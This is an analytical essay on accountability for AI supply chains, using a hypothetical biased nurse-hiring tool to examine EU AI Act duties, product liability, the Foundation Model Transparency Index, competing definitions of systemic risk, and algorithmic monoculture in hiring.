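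Bovens lists four ways a forum can overcome the problem of many hands within a single organisation. It can hold to account the organisation itself, its head, every member for the whole, or each member for their own share. Punishing every member seems unjust to most people, and working out each share takes a long investigation, so courts tend to pursue the organisation and parliaments its head. Neither option is available for a supply chain, which is not a legal person that a court can summon and has no head.

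### How far each firm can see

Much of the earlier work on AI accountability assumed a single organisation that investigators could examine from the inside. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, argue that this assumption is out of date. A firm in a supply chain generally knows the firms it has contracts with, and perhaps the firms those deal with, but not the ones further along. They call this limit the accountability horizon. In one of their examples, a company sells universities exam-monitoring software that runs on Amazon's face recognition. A student whose face the software fails to recognise deals with the university, which deals with the software company. Amazon does not know that the student exists, and the student may never learn that Amazon was involved.

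Even a firm and its direct supplier may not know what the other has done to a model. Each firm that builds on a language model can add standing instructions, known as a system prompt, but *Position is Power* (2025) points out that each sees only the instructions it wrote. Suppose the developer's hidden prompt favours concise, fluent writing and the hiring firm's prompt favours good communicators. Together, the prompts may penalise a nurse whose English is correct but stiff, though neither firm wrote anything objectionable. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) described researchers' evidence about which organisations supply which others as still relatively underdeveloped in November 2026.

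Cobbe and colleagues think risk management is arguably the wrong approach for these supply chains. Laws such as the AI Act rely on firms to assess and manage risks, but a proper assessment requires knowing both how a model was developed and where people use it, and often nobody knows both.

How much a developer knows about its customers is partly its own choice. AI providers say they make few checks on who their customers are or what they intend, although banks have long had to make such checks. A developer that bills for every request and forbids certain uses in its terms can find out a good deal about a large customer if it wants to. A hiring firm that uses the model is in a much weaker position, because it needs the developer far more than the developer needs it. It must accept the contract as offered and cannot insist on seeing the training data. A legal duty to pass information down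 the chain therefore gives such firms information they would not get by bargaining.

### The rejected nurses

A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, took the Cobbe paper to show that often no one can legitimately hold any single entity accountable for an algorithm's output. The hospital's case is a way to test this claim.

Suppose 1,000 nurses apply, the tool ranks them, and the hospital interviews the top 100. Three hundred of the applicants trained abroad. They are as well qualified as the rest, so about 30 of them should reach the top 100, but only six do.

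At first nobody notices a problem. The hospital's managers meet 100 strong candidates and are pleased with the tool. Each rejected nurse gets a polite email and doesn't know how the other 999 applicants fared. The text the developer used for pretraining may have led the model to associate slightly foreign English with poor work. Fine-tuning on the hiring firm's old applications taught the model to copy the choices of past recruiters, some of whom distrusted foreign diplomas. The hospital never looked at any applicants below the cut-off.

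The hiring firm could have discovered most of this before it sold the tool. It could take 500 applications, rewrite each in more idiomatic English without changing the facts, and have both the original model and its own fine-tuned model score both versions out of 100. If the rewritten applications score 2 points higher on average with the original model and 9 points higher with the fine-tuned one, most of the bias came from fine-tuning. Swapping the name of the nursing college would test for bias against foreign diplomas. Cooper and colleagues were right to treat tracing such harms as a solvable technical challenge rather than a limit on what anyone can know.

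Such tests are not always conclusive. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) points out that AI supply chains lack the modularity that lets manufacturers isolate and correct a failure. The bias may come from an interaction between the fine-tuning and the hospital's instructions, and the developer may since have replaced the original model.

The hospital could have noticed the problem without technical skill, since it alone held all 1,000 applications and the results. A random sample of 50 from the 900 it rejected would have included about 16 nurses who trained abroad, and a competent recruiter would soon have wondered why they were rejected. The developer could have tested its model for bias against foreign-sounding English in general, and only the developer could change the pretraining data. But the developer had never seen the hiring firm's file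 and did not know about the cut-off.

More than one party is to blame, but on these facts the hiring firm deserves most of it. The firm knew what the tool was for, chose to treat old decisions as correct answers and could test the result. If the original model had shown the 9-point gap by itself, the developer would deserve most of the blame, because it could fix the problem once instead of leaving every firm that rents the model to discover it separately.

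Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, would also divide duties according to each firm's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. But they would keep the firm that uses the AI in its own regulated activity, here the hospital, mainly responsible for it. A good practical reason for this is that the nurses can easily identify the hospital. The party that answers first need not be the one most at fault, as long as it can recover the cost from firms further up the supply chain.

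The remedies available to the nurses also depend on how soon somebody notices the harm. Hopkins and colleagues distinguish between stopping, correcting, compensating for and preventing a harm. The hospital can stop using the tool the same day, and can reread the 900 applications while it still has vacancies. Once other people have the jobs, the main remedy left is compensation.

### What each firm must tell the next

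EU law divides responsibilities among the firms in the AI supply chain. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) sorts these firms into model providers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers. A firm can have more than one of these roles. Our hiring firm, for example, both fine-tunes a model and integrates it into a product.

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have covered new models since 2 August 2025 (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The provider must give firms that build on its model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do and to meet their own legal obligations. This information must include the model's intended tasks, permitted uses, and input and output formats, as well as the type and origin of its training data.

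The provider must also keep a fuller file for the AI Office that includes the methods it used to detect bias in its data, but it does not have to give downstream firms this information. The hiring firm therefore has no automatic right to learn what it most needs to know, which is whether anyone checked the model's training text for bias. The Code of Practice partly fills this gap, because providers that sign it promise to answer further questions, normally within 14 days, when a downstream provider needs the answer to understand the model or comply with the Act.

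PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* summarises how the Commission divides the remaining duties. The upstream provider keeps the duties for the model, and the firm that integrates it takes on those for the finished system. The duties for a hiring tool are heavy because the Act classes recruitment as a high-risk use. The integrating firm will have to examine its data for bias, test the tool's accuracy and design it so that a person can oversee it. The hospital will have to follow the instructions, put a competent person in charge of oversight and tell applicants that it uses the tool. These rules start to apply in December 2027. The Act also entitles a rejected nurse to an explanation of the tool's part in the decision, but she has to get it from the hospital, which can explain only what it knows about the tool.

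Cobbe and colleagues criticised the proposed Act for leaving the developer without duties. The final law gives the developer duties, but it still requires the hiring firm to vouch for a product whose largest component the firm cannot inspect.

### When a fine-tuner becomes a provider

The hiring firm changed the model's parameters, but this alone does not give it a model provider's duties. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a firm that modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than one third of the compute used to train the original, which rules out almost all firms. *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, by the law firm Freshfields, gives the underlying test, which is whether the modified model differs significantly from the original in generality, capability or systemic risk. The compute threshold is a substitute for measuring that difference directly.

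To see how high the threshold is, suppose the hiring firm had fine-tuned GPT-3 on 100,000 applications of 1,000 tokens each, or 10⁸ tokens in total. The rule for estimating compute gives

6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × 10⁸ ≈ 1.05 × 10²⁰ FLOP

One third of GPT-3's training compute is about 1.05 × 10²³ FLOP, a thousand times as much. The firm would need 100 million applications to reach it.

This spares small firms a lot of paperwork, but the amount of compute a firm uses doesn't measure how its work changed the model. The hiring firm gave its tool a serious bias with a thousandth of the compute that would have made it a provider. The flaw in the rule does little damage here, because the firm still has the duties that come with selling a high-risk system. It matters more when somebody uses a little fine-tuning to remove a model's safeguards and then gives the model away without building a product.

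The rule depends on how much compute the original model took. According to Freshfields, a firm that does not know this amount and cannot estimate it uses one third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and one third of 10²³ FLOP for any other general-purpose model.

### Who pays the nurses

Fines under the AI Act go to public authorities, so the nurses have to look for compensation elsewhere, most obviously under the law against discrimination at work. In EU countries, if a nurse can show facts that suggest discrimination because of her ethnic origin, the employer has to prove that there was none. Her claim is against the hospital, because it did the hiring. A nurse whom the tool marked down for an unusual page layout suffered from the same carelessness but probably has no claim against anyone.

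An American court has been willing to consider whether a software supplier is liable for discrimination in its customers' hiring. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let Derek Mobley sue Workday as an agent of the employers that used its software. Mobley said he had applied for more than 100 jobs through the software without success. The judge did not decide whether Workday had discriminated.

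If the hospital has to pay, it can try to recover the money from the hiring firm, which can then try to recover it from the developer. The hiring firm's attempt will often fail. Cobbe and colleagues found that AI providers use their standard contracts to disclaim legal accountability for what happens through their services. A small customer has little chance of negotiating different terms.

Product liability reduces the need to establish who was at fault. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly counts software as a product. The victim has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that anybody was careless. The maker of a defective component is liable alongside the maker of the finished product, and the victim can claim the full amount from either.

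A model inside a tutoring app would probably count as a component. If the app told a child to mix bleach with acid and the fumes injured him, his parents could sue both the developer and the tutoring firm, whatever the contract between the two companies said. The court could order either company to hand over evidence, and could presume a defect if that company refused. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the parents may only need to show that a defect was likely. The developer could avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That defence might be valuable to companies whose models behave unexpectedly, though member states can restrict it.

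This is the closest EU law comes to solving the problem of many hands, but it does not help the nurses. The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. Discrimination and lost earnings from a job someone never got are not grounds for a claim on their own.

The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in September 2022, was meant for cases like the nurses', and the Commission gave discrimination in recruitment as an example. It would have let courts order a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk system and, in some circumstances, presume that a company's breach of duty had caused the system's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The nurses still have their claim against the hospital, where the burden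 of proof can already shift, but suing the hiring firm and the developer, which hold most of the evidence, will be harder than it would have been under the directive.

### Responsibility inside the developer

When a regulator decides to hold the developer responsible, it must also deal with responsibility being spread across many people within the company. Commitment 8 of the Code of Practice addresses this by requiring signatories whose models pose systemic risk to assign four roles: risk ownership, risk support and monitoring, risk assurance, and risk oversight.

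Suppose tests before a release show that a model gives real help to someone planning a cyberattack. The risk owner, perhaps the executive in charge of research, has to manage that risk and decide on safeguards. A chief risk officer who does not run the research supports and monitors this process. Internal auditors, with outside help if need be, assess whether the company's procedures are adequate and report to the board. A board committee oversees all of this. Banks have long used a similar arrangement, mainly to separate the people who check a risk from those who profit from taking it.

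The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published on 28 October, interprets the commitment, compares it with good practice in other safety-critical industries, and gives companies a checklist for assigning the roles. The study also covers two supporting measures, which require companies to give people in these roles enough staff, money, information and computing power, and to promote a healthy attitude to risk. It concentrates on the four roles on the grounds that they needed clarification most. The need for clarification 15 months after the Code appeared suggests that companies had been unsure what was expected of them. The study is useful guidance, but it is not evidence that any company follows it.

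In Bovens's terms, Commitment 8 combines holding the head of an organisation to account with working out each person's share of the responsibility. Most of the explaining happens inside the company, with the board as the forum. But the company must describe the roles in the safety framework it gives the AI Office, so an official investigating an incident knows whom to ask. None of this would apply to the nurses' case, because a biased ranking at one hospital is not a systemic risk.

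### The Transparency Index

The public has no right to see most of the information that passes between providers, customers and the AI Office. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have produced since 2023, measures what companies choose to publish. The researchers score each company on 100 indicators, each worth one point. A company earns a point for disclosing how much compute it used in the final training run, another for disclosing how it pays the people who produce its training data, and another if outsiders could reproduce its risk tests.

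| Edition | Companies | Where the information came from | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Public sources | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Reports the companies submitted | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Reports from seven companies, the team's own search for six | 40 | 95 |

The average score rose in 2024 and fell in 2025, and the method changed both times. In 2024 companies could include previously unpublished information in their reports, and each did so for 16.6 indicators on average. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, attribute much of the 2024 improvement to these disclosures. For 2025 the team rewrote the indicators and, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), set a higher standard for several of them.

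The mix of companies changed too. The 2025 edition scored Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI for the first time, and all four did badly. Without them the average would have been about 49, so they account for roughly half of the fall. It is not known how much of the rest is due to harder questions.

The evidence of a retreat is firmer at individual companies. AI21 Labs published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025, so a firm modifying AI21's latest model would have to estimate the compute or use the Commission's fallback figures. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, and Mistral's fell by 37 points. Falls that large are hard to attribute to the new indicators, since Amazon's score fell by only 2 points and Anthropic's by 5 under the same indicators.

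Comparisons within one year are more reliable than the trend, because every company faces the same questions. In 2025 IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* concludes that disclosure depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses. This is weak evidence, given so few companies, that customers like our hiring firm may get more information from a supplier that depends on them.

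### Whether disclosure is enough

It is fair to object that a company that publishes a great deal but can ignore every question about what it publishes is not accountable to anyone. Bovens's definition of accountability supports this objection. He argues that openness may give a forum the information it needs, but that providing information amounts to being held to account only when consequences are possible.

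The consequences need not be legal, however. Bovens counts bad publicity as one, and he points out that ombudsmen in many countries get results without the power to punish anyone. By that standard the Index has several elements of accountability, because its team asks companies questions, lets them respond and publishes a judgement that can embarrass them. It most clearly lacks an obligation for companies to answer. The team contacted 23 companies and scored 13, and it had to collect the information itself for six of those.

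Publicity can embarrass a company into disclosing information, but it is a weak means of making it continue. Bovens mentions a similar pressure on schools in Britain and the Netherlands, where inspectors put their reports online. Few parents seem to act on the reports, but head teachers increasingly feel that they have to explain themselves in public. Every company that the Index scored in both 2023 and 2024 published something new the second time. In 2025, however, five of the largest developers ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that such companies want to avoid a very low score but see little to gain from a high one. xAI's score of 14 suggests that some companies don't mind even a low score.

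The objection therefore holds against voluntary disclosure, but not against disclosure in general. One body can obtain information and another can impose consequences. METR, which used Anthropic's internal data to assess the pace of AI research there in 2026, cannot punish the company, but a regulator or an investor can read the result. The AI Office has been able to demand information and seek fines since August 2026. A court can also act on what a developer has disclosed, as may happen in California's suit against OpenAI.

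A published account of how the developer checked its training data for bias might cost the developer money if the nurses' lawyer could use it as evidence, or if the hiring firm read it while choosing between two suppliers. Publication alone would not have that effect.

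## What systemic risk means

The AI Act's heaviest duties for developers concern systemic risks, but it is hard to say whether a biased ranking would become one if it spread from one hospital to 500. EU lawmakers took the term "systemic risk" from finance, where it has a fairly clear meaning, and changed it considerably when they applied it to online platforms and then to AI models.

### The idea from finance

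Economists use "systemic risk" to mean the danger that a whole financial system stops working. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) quotes one of the most cited definitions, by George Kaufman and Kenneth Scott: the risk that a whole system will break down, not just its "individual parts or components".

Suppose four banks each have €5 billion of capital, which absorbs losses. Bank B has lent €8 billion to Bank A, C has lent the same to B, and D the same to C. If A fails and repays nothing, B loses more than its capital and fails, which brings down C and then D. If each loan had been €4 billion, B would have survived with €1 billion of capital left, and C and D would have lost nothing. Bank A is in the same state in both cases, so nobody could tell by examining A alone whether its failure would be systemic.

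In September 2008, the investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt. Reserve Primary, a fund that many investors considered as safe as a bank account, held $785 million of Lehman's debt and could no longer pay back a full dollar for each share. Investors then pulled money out of other funds too, and companies that borrowed from those funds to cover everyday costs struggled to get loans. Many banks were already weak because they had bought securities that depended on American house prices. Two banks that had never dealt with each other could fail in the same month if both had bought these securities. Similarly, firms that build on the same AI model can share its faults even if they have no contact with each other.

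What counts as a breakdown depends on the system. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) points out that a financial collapse and a pandemic spread through different structures, so anyone who calls a risk systemic has to say which system is in danger. Identifying that system is harder for AI than for banking. In *Regulating Uncertainty*, Carey (2025) writes that financial crises begin within a network of institutions and have a long documented history, whereas many risks of general-purpose AI come from a model's interaction with society and remain speculative.

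### Three meanings in EU law

After the 2008 crisis, the EU created the European Systemic Risk Board to oversee the financial system as a whole. Its founding regulation defines systemic risk as a risk of disruption in the financial system that could seriously harm the real economy and the internal market. According to a summary on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the current wording covers harm to a single member state's economy and treats every type of financial firm and market as potentially important to the system.

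The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 law on online services, does not define systemic risk. Article 34 instead lists four groups of risks that the largest services must assess: illegal content; harm to fundamental rights; harm to public debate, elections and public security; and gender-based violence and harm to public health, children and people's physical and mental well-being. The list is not exhaustive. This duty applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population.

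The AI Act of 2024 has a definition again, in Article 3(65), but it starts from what a model can do.

| | Financial regulation | Digital Services Act | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Definition | Open list | Definition |
| What is in danger | The financial system and, through it, the economy | Rights, elections, security, health, children | Health, safety, security, rights or society, with an effect on the EU market |
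| Where the risk comes from | Inside or outside the financial system | A very large online service | The capabilities of the most advanced models |
| How it spreads | Between firms and markets | Among users | From a model to the products built on it |

Only the financial regulation names a system that might stop working.

### The AI Act's definition, piece by piece

The definition on the European Commission's *Article 3* page first requires the risk to be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed what the most advanced general-purpose models have shown.

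The scope of the definition depends on the word "specific", which Hacker and colleagues think could have three meanings. The first is that a whole category of risk, such as cyberattacks, must be unique to the most advanced models. The definition would then cover very little, because older models can help with cyberattacks too. The second is that the most advanced models only need to have the relevant capability, even if other models share it. That would cover nearly everything, since every language model can produce text. They conclude, with some regret, that the Act uses the third meaning, which requires the risk to be significantly greater in the most advanced models.

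Suppose an amateur has a 1% chance of making a dangerous pathogen without a model, 2% with an older model and 10% with a frontier model. The increase from 2% to 10% makes the risk specific to the frontier model. Now suppose that both models mark down foreign-sounding English by 9 points. On this reading, that is not a systemic risk, however much harm it does, because the harm is no greater with the frontier model.

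The comparison also changes whenever someone releases a better model. Hacker and colleagues worry that GPT-4o, for example, could lose its status within months, even if its users and flaws stayed the same. They would prefer a fixed reference point, such as the state of the art when the Act took effect in August 2024, but the AI Office's guidelines reject a fixed level.

The risk must also have "a significant impact on the Union market". This condition probably reflects the Act's legal basis, the EU's power to harmonise the internal market, although the DSA rests on the same power and has no such condition. The condition means that someone who thinks a model threatens elections has to explain how that affects the market. Hacker and colleagues argue that EU law builds fundamental rights into the market, so harm to those rights affects it. But they admit that the wording is inconclusive and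 would rather delete the condition.

The impact may come from the models' reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. This is the broadest part of the definition. *Recital 110*, one of the Act's explanatory notes, lists examples including major accidents, discriminatory content, models that copy themselves, and a chain reaction that affects an entire city.

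Finally, the risk must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", which means from the model into the products that other firms build on it. This condition comes closest to the financial idea of systemic risk. But the harm only has to spread from the model to those products, and one failing product does not have to bring down another.

It isn't entirely clear how this definition relates to the classification of models. Hacker and colleagues argue that a very capable model with near-perfect safeguards should not count as posing systemic risk. *Recital 111*, another explanatory note, copied on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's site, suggests otherwise, because either high-impact capabilities or a large market impact through reach is enough for a model to count. The 10²⁵ FLOP threshold formally creates a presumption of high-impact capabilities.

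### Four criteria and four levels

Hacker and colleagues propose a definition of their own, which draws on finance, nuclear safety and the study of complex systems. They assess a risk by four criteria:

- **Scale.** The damage affects a large part of a system or population.
- **Collective harm.** The damage is more than the sum of what individuals suffer. If courts can no longer trust documentary evidence, for instance, everyone loses something, including people who never saw a forged document.
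- **Irreversibility.** Nobody may be able to undo the damage.
- **Complexity.** The parts of the system interact, so a failure can cascade in ways that are hard to predict.

They then distinguish four levels at which such a risk can arise. With a *single model*, many organisations depend on it and inherit its faults, as when the same bias turns up in hiring, lending and content moderation. With *several models*, different systems fail together because their developers used similar data or designs, as when trading programs all sell at the same moment.

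A risk can also come from combining a *model and a platform*. Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, produced so many sexualised images of people without their consent that Hacker and colleagues call this the industrialisation of sexual harassment. The model made the images, and the platform supplied the users and the audience. The last level combines a *model and an institution*. If a police force uses a model trained on past arrests to decide where to patrol, officers will make more arrests in those places, and the new records will seem to confirm the model's predictions.

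The levels are useful because they draw attention to connections that someone examining one bank or one model would miss. They also overlap, since the police force might use the same model as every other force in the country. The criteria are less precise because Hacker and colleagues set no numerical threshold for any of them, so two careful people could apply them to the same case and disagree.

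### Four hard cases

The EU's financial definition covers the following cases only if they disrupt the financial system, so the table uses Kaufman and Scott's more general idea. The answers for the DSA assume that the harm comes through a service large enough to fall under the DSA's strictest rules.

| | Kaufman and Scott | Digital Services Act | AI Act | Hacker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
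| Discrimination at scale | Usually no | Yes | Disputed | Yes |
| Mass hallucination | Rarely | Yes | Probably not | Yes |
| Environmental effects | Possibly | Arguably | Doubtful | Yes |
| One catastrophic misuse | If the damage spreads | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If 500 hospitals reject good nurses for the same bad reason, thousands of people suffer, but the hospitals still hire and the labour market still works. Under Kaufman and Scott's definition, these would be many separate harms. Article 34 of the DSA explicitly names non-discrimination. Hacker and colleagues think the AI Act covers discrimination too, although they say the evidence is mixed on whether it gets worse in more advanced models. Some studies found that developers can train larger models to show less open prejudice, while another found that implicit bias grew with model size in two model families.

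One argument for treating harmful bias as a systemic risk is that firms use the most advanced models in more places. This argument is weak under Article 3(65) of the EU AI Act, because the risk has to be specific to the models' capabilities, and wide use is a matter of reach. Recital 110 mentions harmful bias, so lawmakers considered it, but a recital cannot override the definition.

Hallucinations are false statements that a model presents as fact. Hacker and colleagues mention a Norwegian man whom ChatGPT falsely linked to the murder of children. They do not consider a single case like this systemic, however terrible it is for him, but they would if falsehoods became so common that people stopped trusting their sources of information. The DSA covers false claims about voting as a risk to elections and false claims about a person as a risk to fundamental rights. The AI Act is a poor fit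 for hallucinations because it ties systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and newer models have tended to hallucinate less. In a 2024 comparison that Hacker and colleagues cite, the hallucination rate was 40% for GPT-3.5 and 29% for GPT-4. A better model's errors may be more convincing and so more dangerous, but they think this gives at best a narrow basis for treating hallucinations as a systemic risk under the Act.

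They also argue that environmental damage counts under the AI Act, because the most advanced models use disproportionate amounts of energy and climate change affects the market. This seems a stretch, because the damage comes from the electricity and water that data centres use to train and run a model, and only indirectly from what the model can do. Article 34 of the DSA does not mention the environment, so the case under that law depends on scholars' arguments that climate damage harms public health and fundamental rights.

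If one person used a model to make a virus and started a pandemic, an economist would call the release a shock and look for the systemic risk in what followed, such as crowded hospitals and broken supply chains. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) excludes misuse from systemic risk and reserves the term for harm from interactions between AI systems and society, which can occur even when every system works as intended. But under the AI Act, such a pandemic is the clearest of the four cases. The Code of Practice names four systemic risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It lists discrimination and the environment only among the things a company should consider when it looks for further risks.

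Hacker and colleagues' framework covers all four cases, so it seems better at separating large harms from small ones than at separating systemic harms from other large harms. The AI Act's definition has nearly the opposite problem, because it fits the virus, where a single act could do the damage, but is hard to apply to biases and errors that spread because thousands of firms depend on the same model.

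### ChatGPT under two laws

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties, which include assessing and reducing systemic risks. Only Google Search and Microsoft's Bing had held this status before, and it does not imply any wrongdoing, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026).

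The search engine label fits ChatGPT awkwardly, because a search engine under the DSA lets people search, in principle, all websites, while ChatGPT answers many questions without searching. The Commission therefore calls it a "hybrid service". The 159.1 million users are those of its search function, and commentators disagree about how much else the designation covers. The Next Web reports that it does not cover the conversational part, where people may become emotionally dependent on a chatbot. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, think the chat function may count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI has to assess. They add that the Commission can examine the training data and the ranking of sources in any case, because both affect search results.

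The models behind ChatGPT also fall under the AI Act, and the two laws together cover harms unevenly. If ChatGPT's search function gives voters the wrong election date, the DSA clearly applies, while the AI Act's rules on systemic risk probably don't. If the chat function helps somebody attack a power grid, the AI Act clearly applies, but whether the DSA does may depend on whether Vermeulen and Lemoine are right. If the hiring firm rents the same model and its tool rejects nurses at 500 hospitals, the DSA, which has the broader idea of systemic risk, does not apply because the tool is neither a platform nor a search engine. The AI Act covers the model, but its idea of systemic risk is narrower, and whether it includes this bias is in dispute.

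Where both laws apply, Recital 118 of the AI Act presumes that a company that manages its risks under the DSA has also met the corresponding AI Act duties, unless significant risks appear that the DSA does not cover. Hacker and colleagues think this can work only if companies assess the model and the service together. A model's error rate is a poor guide to the harm it will do unless the company also knows how many people see each answer and whether they check it.

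### Vagueness, discretion and the appearance of control

Carey mainly objects that the AI Act turns uncertainty about AI into a legal category without reducing it. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by whatever the best models can do at the time, so developers learn little from the definition about which dangers lawmakers wanted to prevent. As a warning, Carey cites EU rules on the mesh of fishing nets, which followed the scientific advice of the day in letting small fish escape. Scientists later questioned the practice because taking the large fish removed those most likely to breed large offspring. The science of AI risk is younger than that of fish stocks and could change just as much.

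Carey objects that companies get to decide much of what the Act's vague wording covers. They help to write the Code of Practice and then assess their own models, and they are likely to favour risks that engineers can measure. Drafts of the Code moved fundamental rights to a secondary list, and the final version largely kept them there. Carey concludes that the Act gives the appearance of regulating while leaving unresolved whether the risks exist and what they include.

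Hacker and colleagues review work by scholars with related worries about political discretion. Griffin argues that applying such broad terms always involves value choices, and so a struggle over who makes them. Palumbo asks whether legislators have given regulators more freedom than a constitution should allow. Loi, Fabbri and Ferrario add that an engineer and a social scientist can legitimately describe the same risk in incompatible ways, and that the law provides no principled way to choose between the two descriptions.

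The objection about appearances is the easiest to test, and the DSA offers some evidence against it. In May 2026 the Commission fined the shopping platform Temu €200 million for failing to assess the systemic risks of illegal products, as PPC Land reports. The Commission enforced the duty to assess systemic risk even though the DSA does not define the term. But it would be much harder to prove that a company had underestimated a chatbot's effect on public debate than to buy a toy and check whether it is legal.

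### The case for a narrow meaning

Some scholars in the same survey regard the AI Act's systemic risk category as precaution under uncertainty, which differs from what financial regulators do. Its narrowness makes more sense on that view. Banks have decades of records on defaults, but nobody has a record of engineered pandemics from which to calculate their frequency, and a regulator who waited for one could act only after a disaster. Other laws, however imperfect, already cover discrimination and false statements. Before the AI Act, EU law gave no one a general duty to find out whether a new model could help make a weapon. A regulator with limited staff can reasonably start there, and with a short list, companies know what they have to test.

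Hacker and colleagues accept most of this as a reason to limit who has duties. Lawmakers may want to spare small firms, give companies a clear rule or concentrate on the most likely sources of danger. They object to building these choices into the definition of systemic risk, because that implies less advanced models cannot create it. They would define the risk broadly and say separately which models the duties cover.

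Their proposal is clearer than the current text, and it would make the developers of the most advanced models take discrimination more seriously. But it might not help the nurses. If the hiring tool ran on an older, cheaper model, that model's developer could still fall outside the duties, even if every hospital in Europe used the tool. Precaution justifies paying special attention to rare catastrophes, but it doesn't justify ignoring a model with unremarkable abilities that is used almost everywhere.

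## Shared models and correlated failures

A flaw in a widely used model can count against the same applicants at every organization that uses it. Researchers use the term "algorithmic monoculture" for many decision-makers relying on the same model or on models that share components. The name comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a whole region's harvest if every field grows the same variety.

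### Five employers

Suppose five employers each wrongly reject 10% of good applicants. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five reject a particular good applicant is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. If they all use the same model with the same cut-off, they wrongly reject the same people, and one good applicant in ten gets five rejections.

Each employer's error rate is 10% in both cases, so an auditor who examined the employers one at a time would find no difference. Even if only a tenth of each employer's mistakes come from a common component, all five will reject about one good applicant in 100, which is still a thousand times the rate for independent mistakes.

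Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, call this effect outcome homogenization and propose a way to measure it. They divide the share of people whom every decision-maker fails by the share expected if the failures were independent. A score of 1 means no more overlap than chance would produce. The five employers using a single model score 10,000.

Human recruiters' mistakes are also correlated, since many recruiters have the same prejudices. But prejudice varies between firms. In one study that Bommasani and colleagues cite, 21% of firms accounted for 46% of the racial bias in interview decisions, so an applicant who met a biased recruiter at one firm had a reasonable chance of fair treatment at the next. A shared tool could remove that chance. By 2021, about 700 companies were using hiring software from one vendor, HireVue.

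Five rejections can also harm a person more than five times as much as one, because a person can still have a career after missing out on one job, but not if every employer turns them away. Bommasani and colleagues draw on the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who argues that people need access to work and education to take part in society as equals.

### How a better algorithm can lead to worse hiring

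Algorithmic monoculture can increase the risk of disaster, much as planting a single crop variety leaves a harvest vulnerable to disease. It can also make decisions worse in normal times, as Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, although people often assume that it improves them.

In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Every candidate has a true value, which is the same for both firms but hidden from them. Each firm can have its own recruiter rank the candidates or buy a ranking from the only algorithm vendor. The two recruiters are equally accurate and make independent errors. The algorithm is more accurate than either recruiter, but it gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available, and candidates accept any offer.

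Suppose, as a simplified example, that two firms are choosing among three candidates worth 10, 5 and 0. An evaluation either ranks the candidates correctly or misjudges the best one and puts her last. A recruiter ranks them correctly 80% of the time and the algorithm 95%. If each firm uses its own recruiter, they both miss the best candidate only when both recruiters misjudge her, which happens 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). If both firms use the same algorithm, they both miss her 5% of the time. The table gives the average value of the person a firm hires.

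| | Other firm uses a recruiter | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own recruiter | 7.30 | 7.08 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 7.83 | 7.25 |

A firm gets a better hire by using the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. So both adopt it, and both end up with 7.25 when they could have had 7.30. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road slows everyone's journey because every driver has a good reason to take it.

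They proved that this can happen however accurate the recruiters are, provided that two conditions hold. First, when two independent rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on either list must be better, on average, than the second candidate on the same list. Second, a firm that hires second must do better when its rival has used a less accurate ranking. The first condition implies that a committee with two posts to fill should hire its first choice, then make a fresh, independent ranking of the remaining candidates instead of taking its original second choice.

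The loss can be small. In one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples it is about 4%, and in another, with three firms, the average hire is worth 0.551 instead of 0.552. In some cases they constructed, though, it is large enough to turn a gain from hiring into a loss. Under one standard model of how people rank things, sharing an algorithm makes no difference. The loss also depends on the algorithm being only modestly better than the recruiters. If it were right 97% of the time in the example above, both firms would be better off sharing it.

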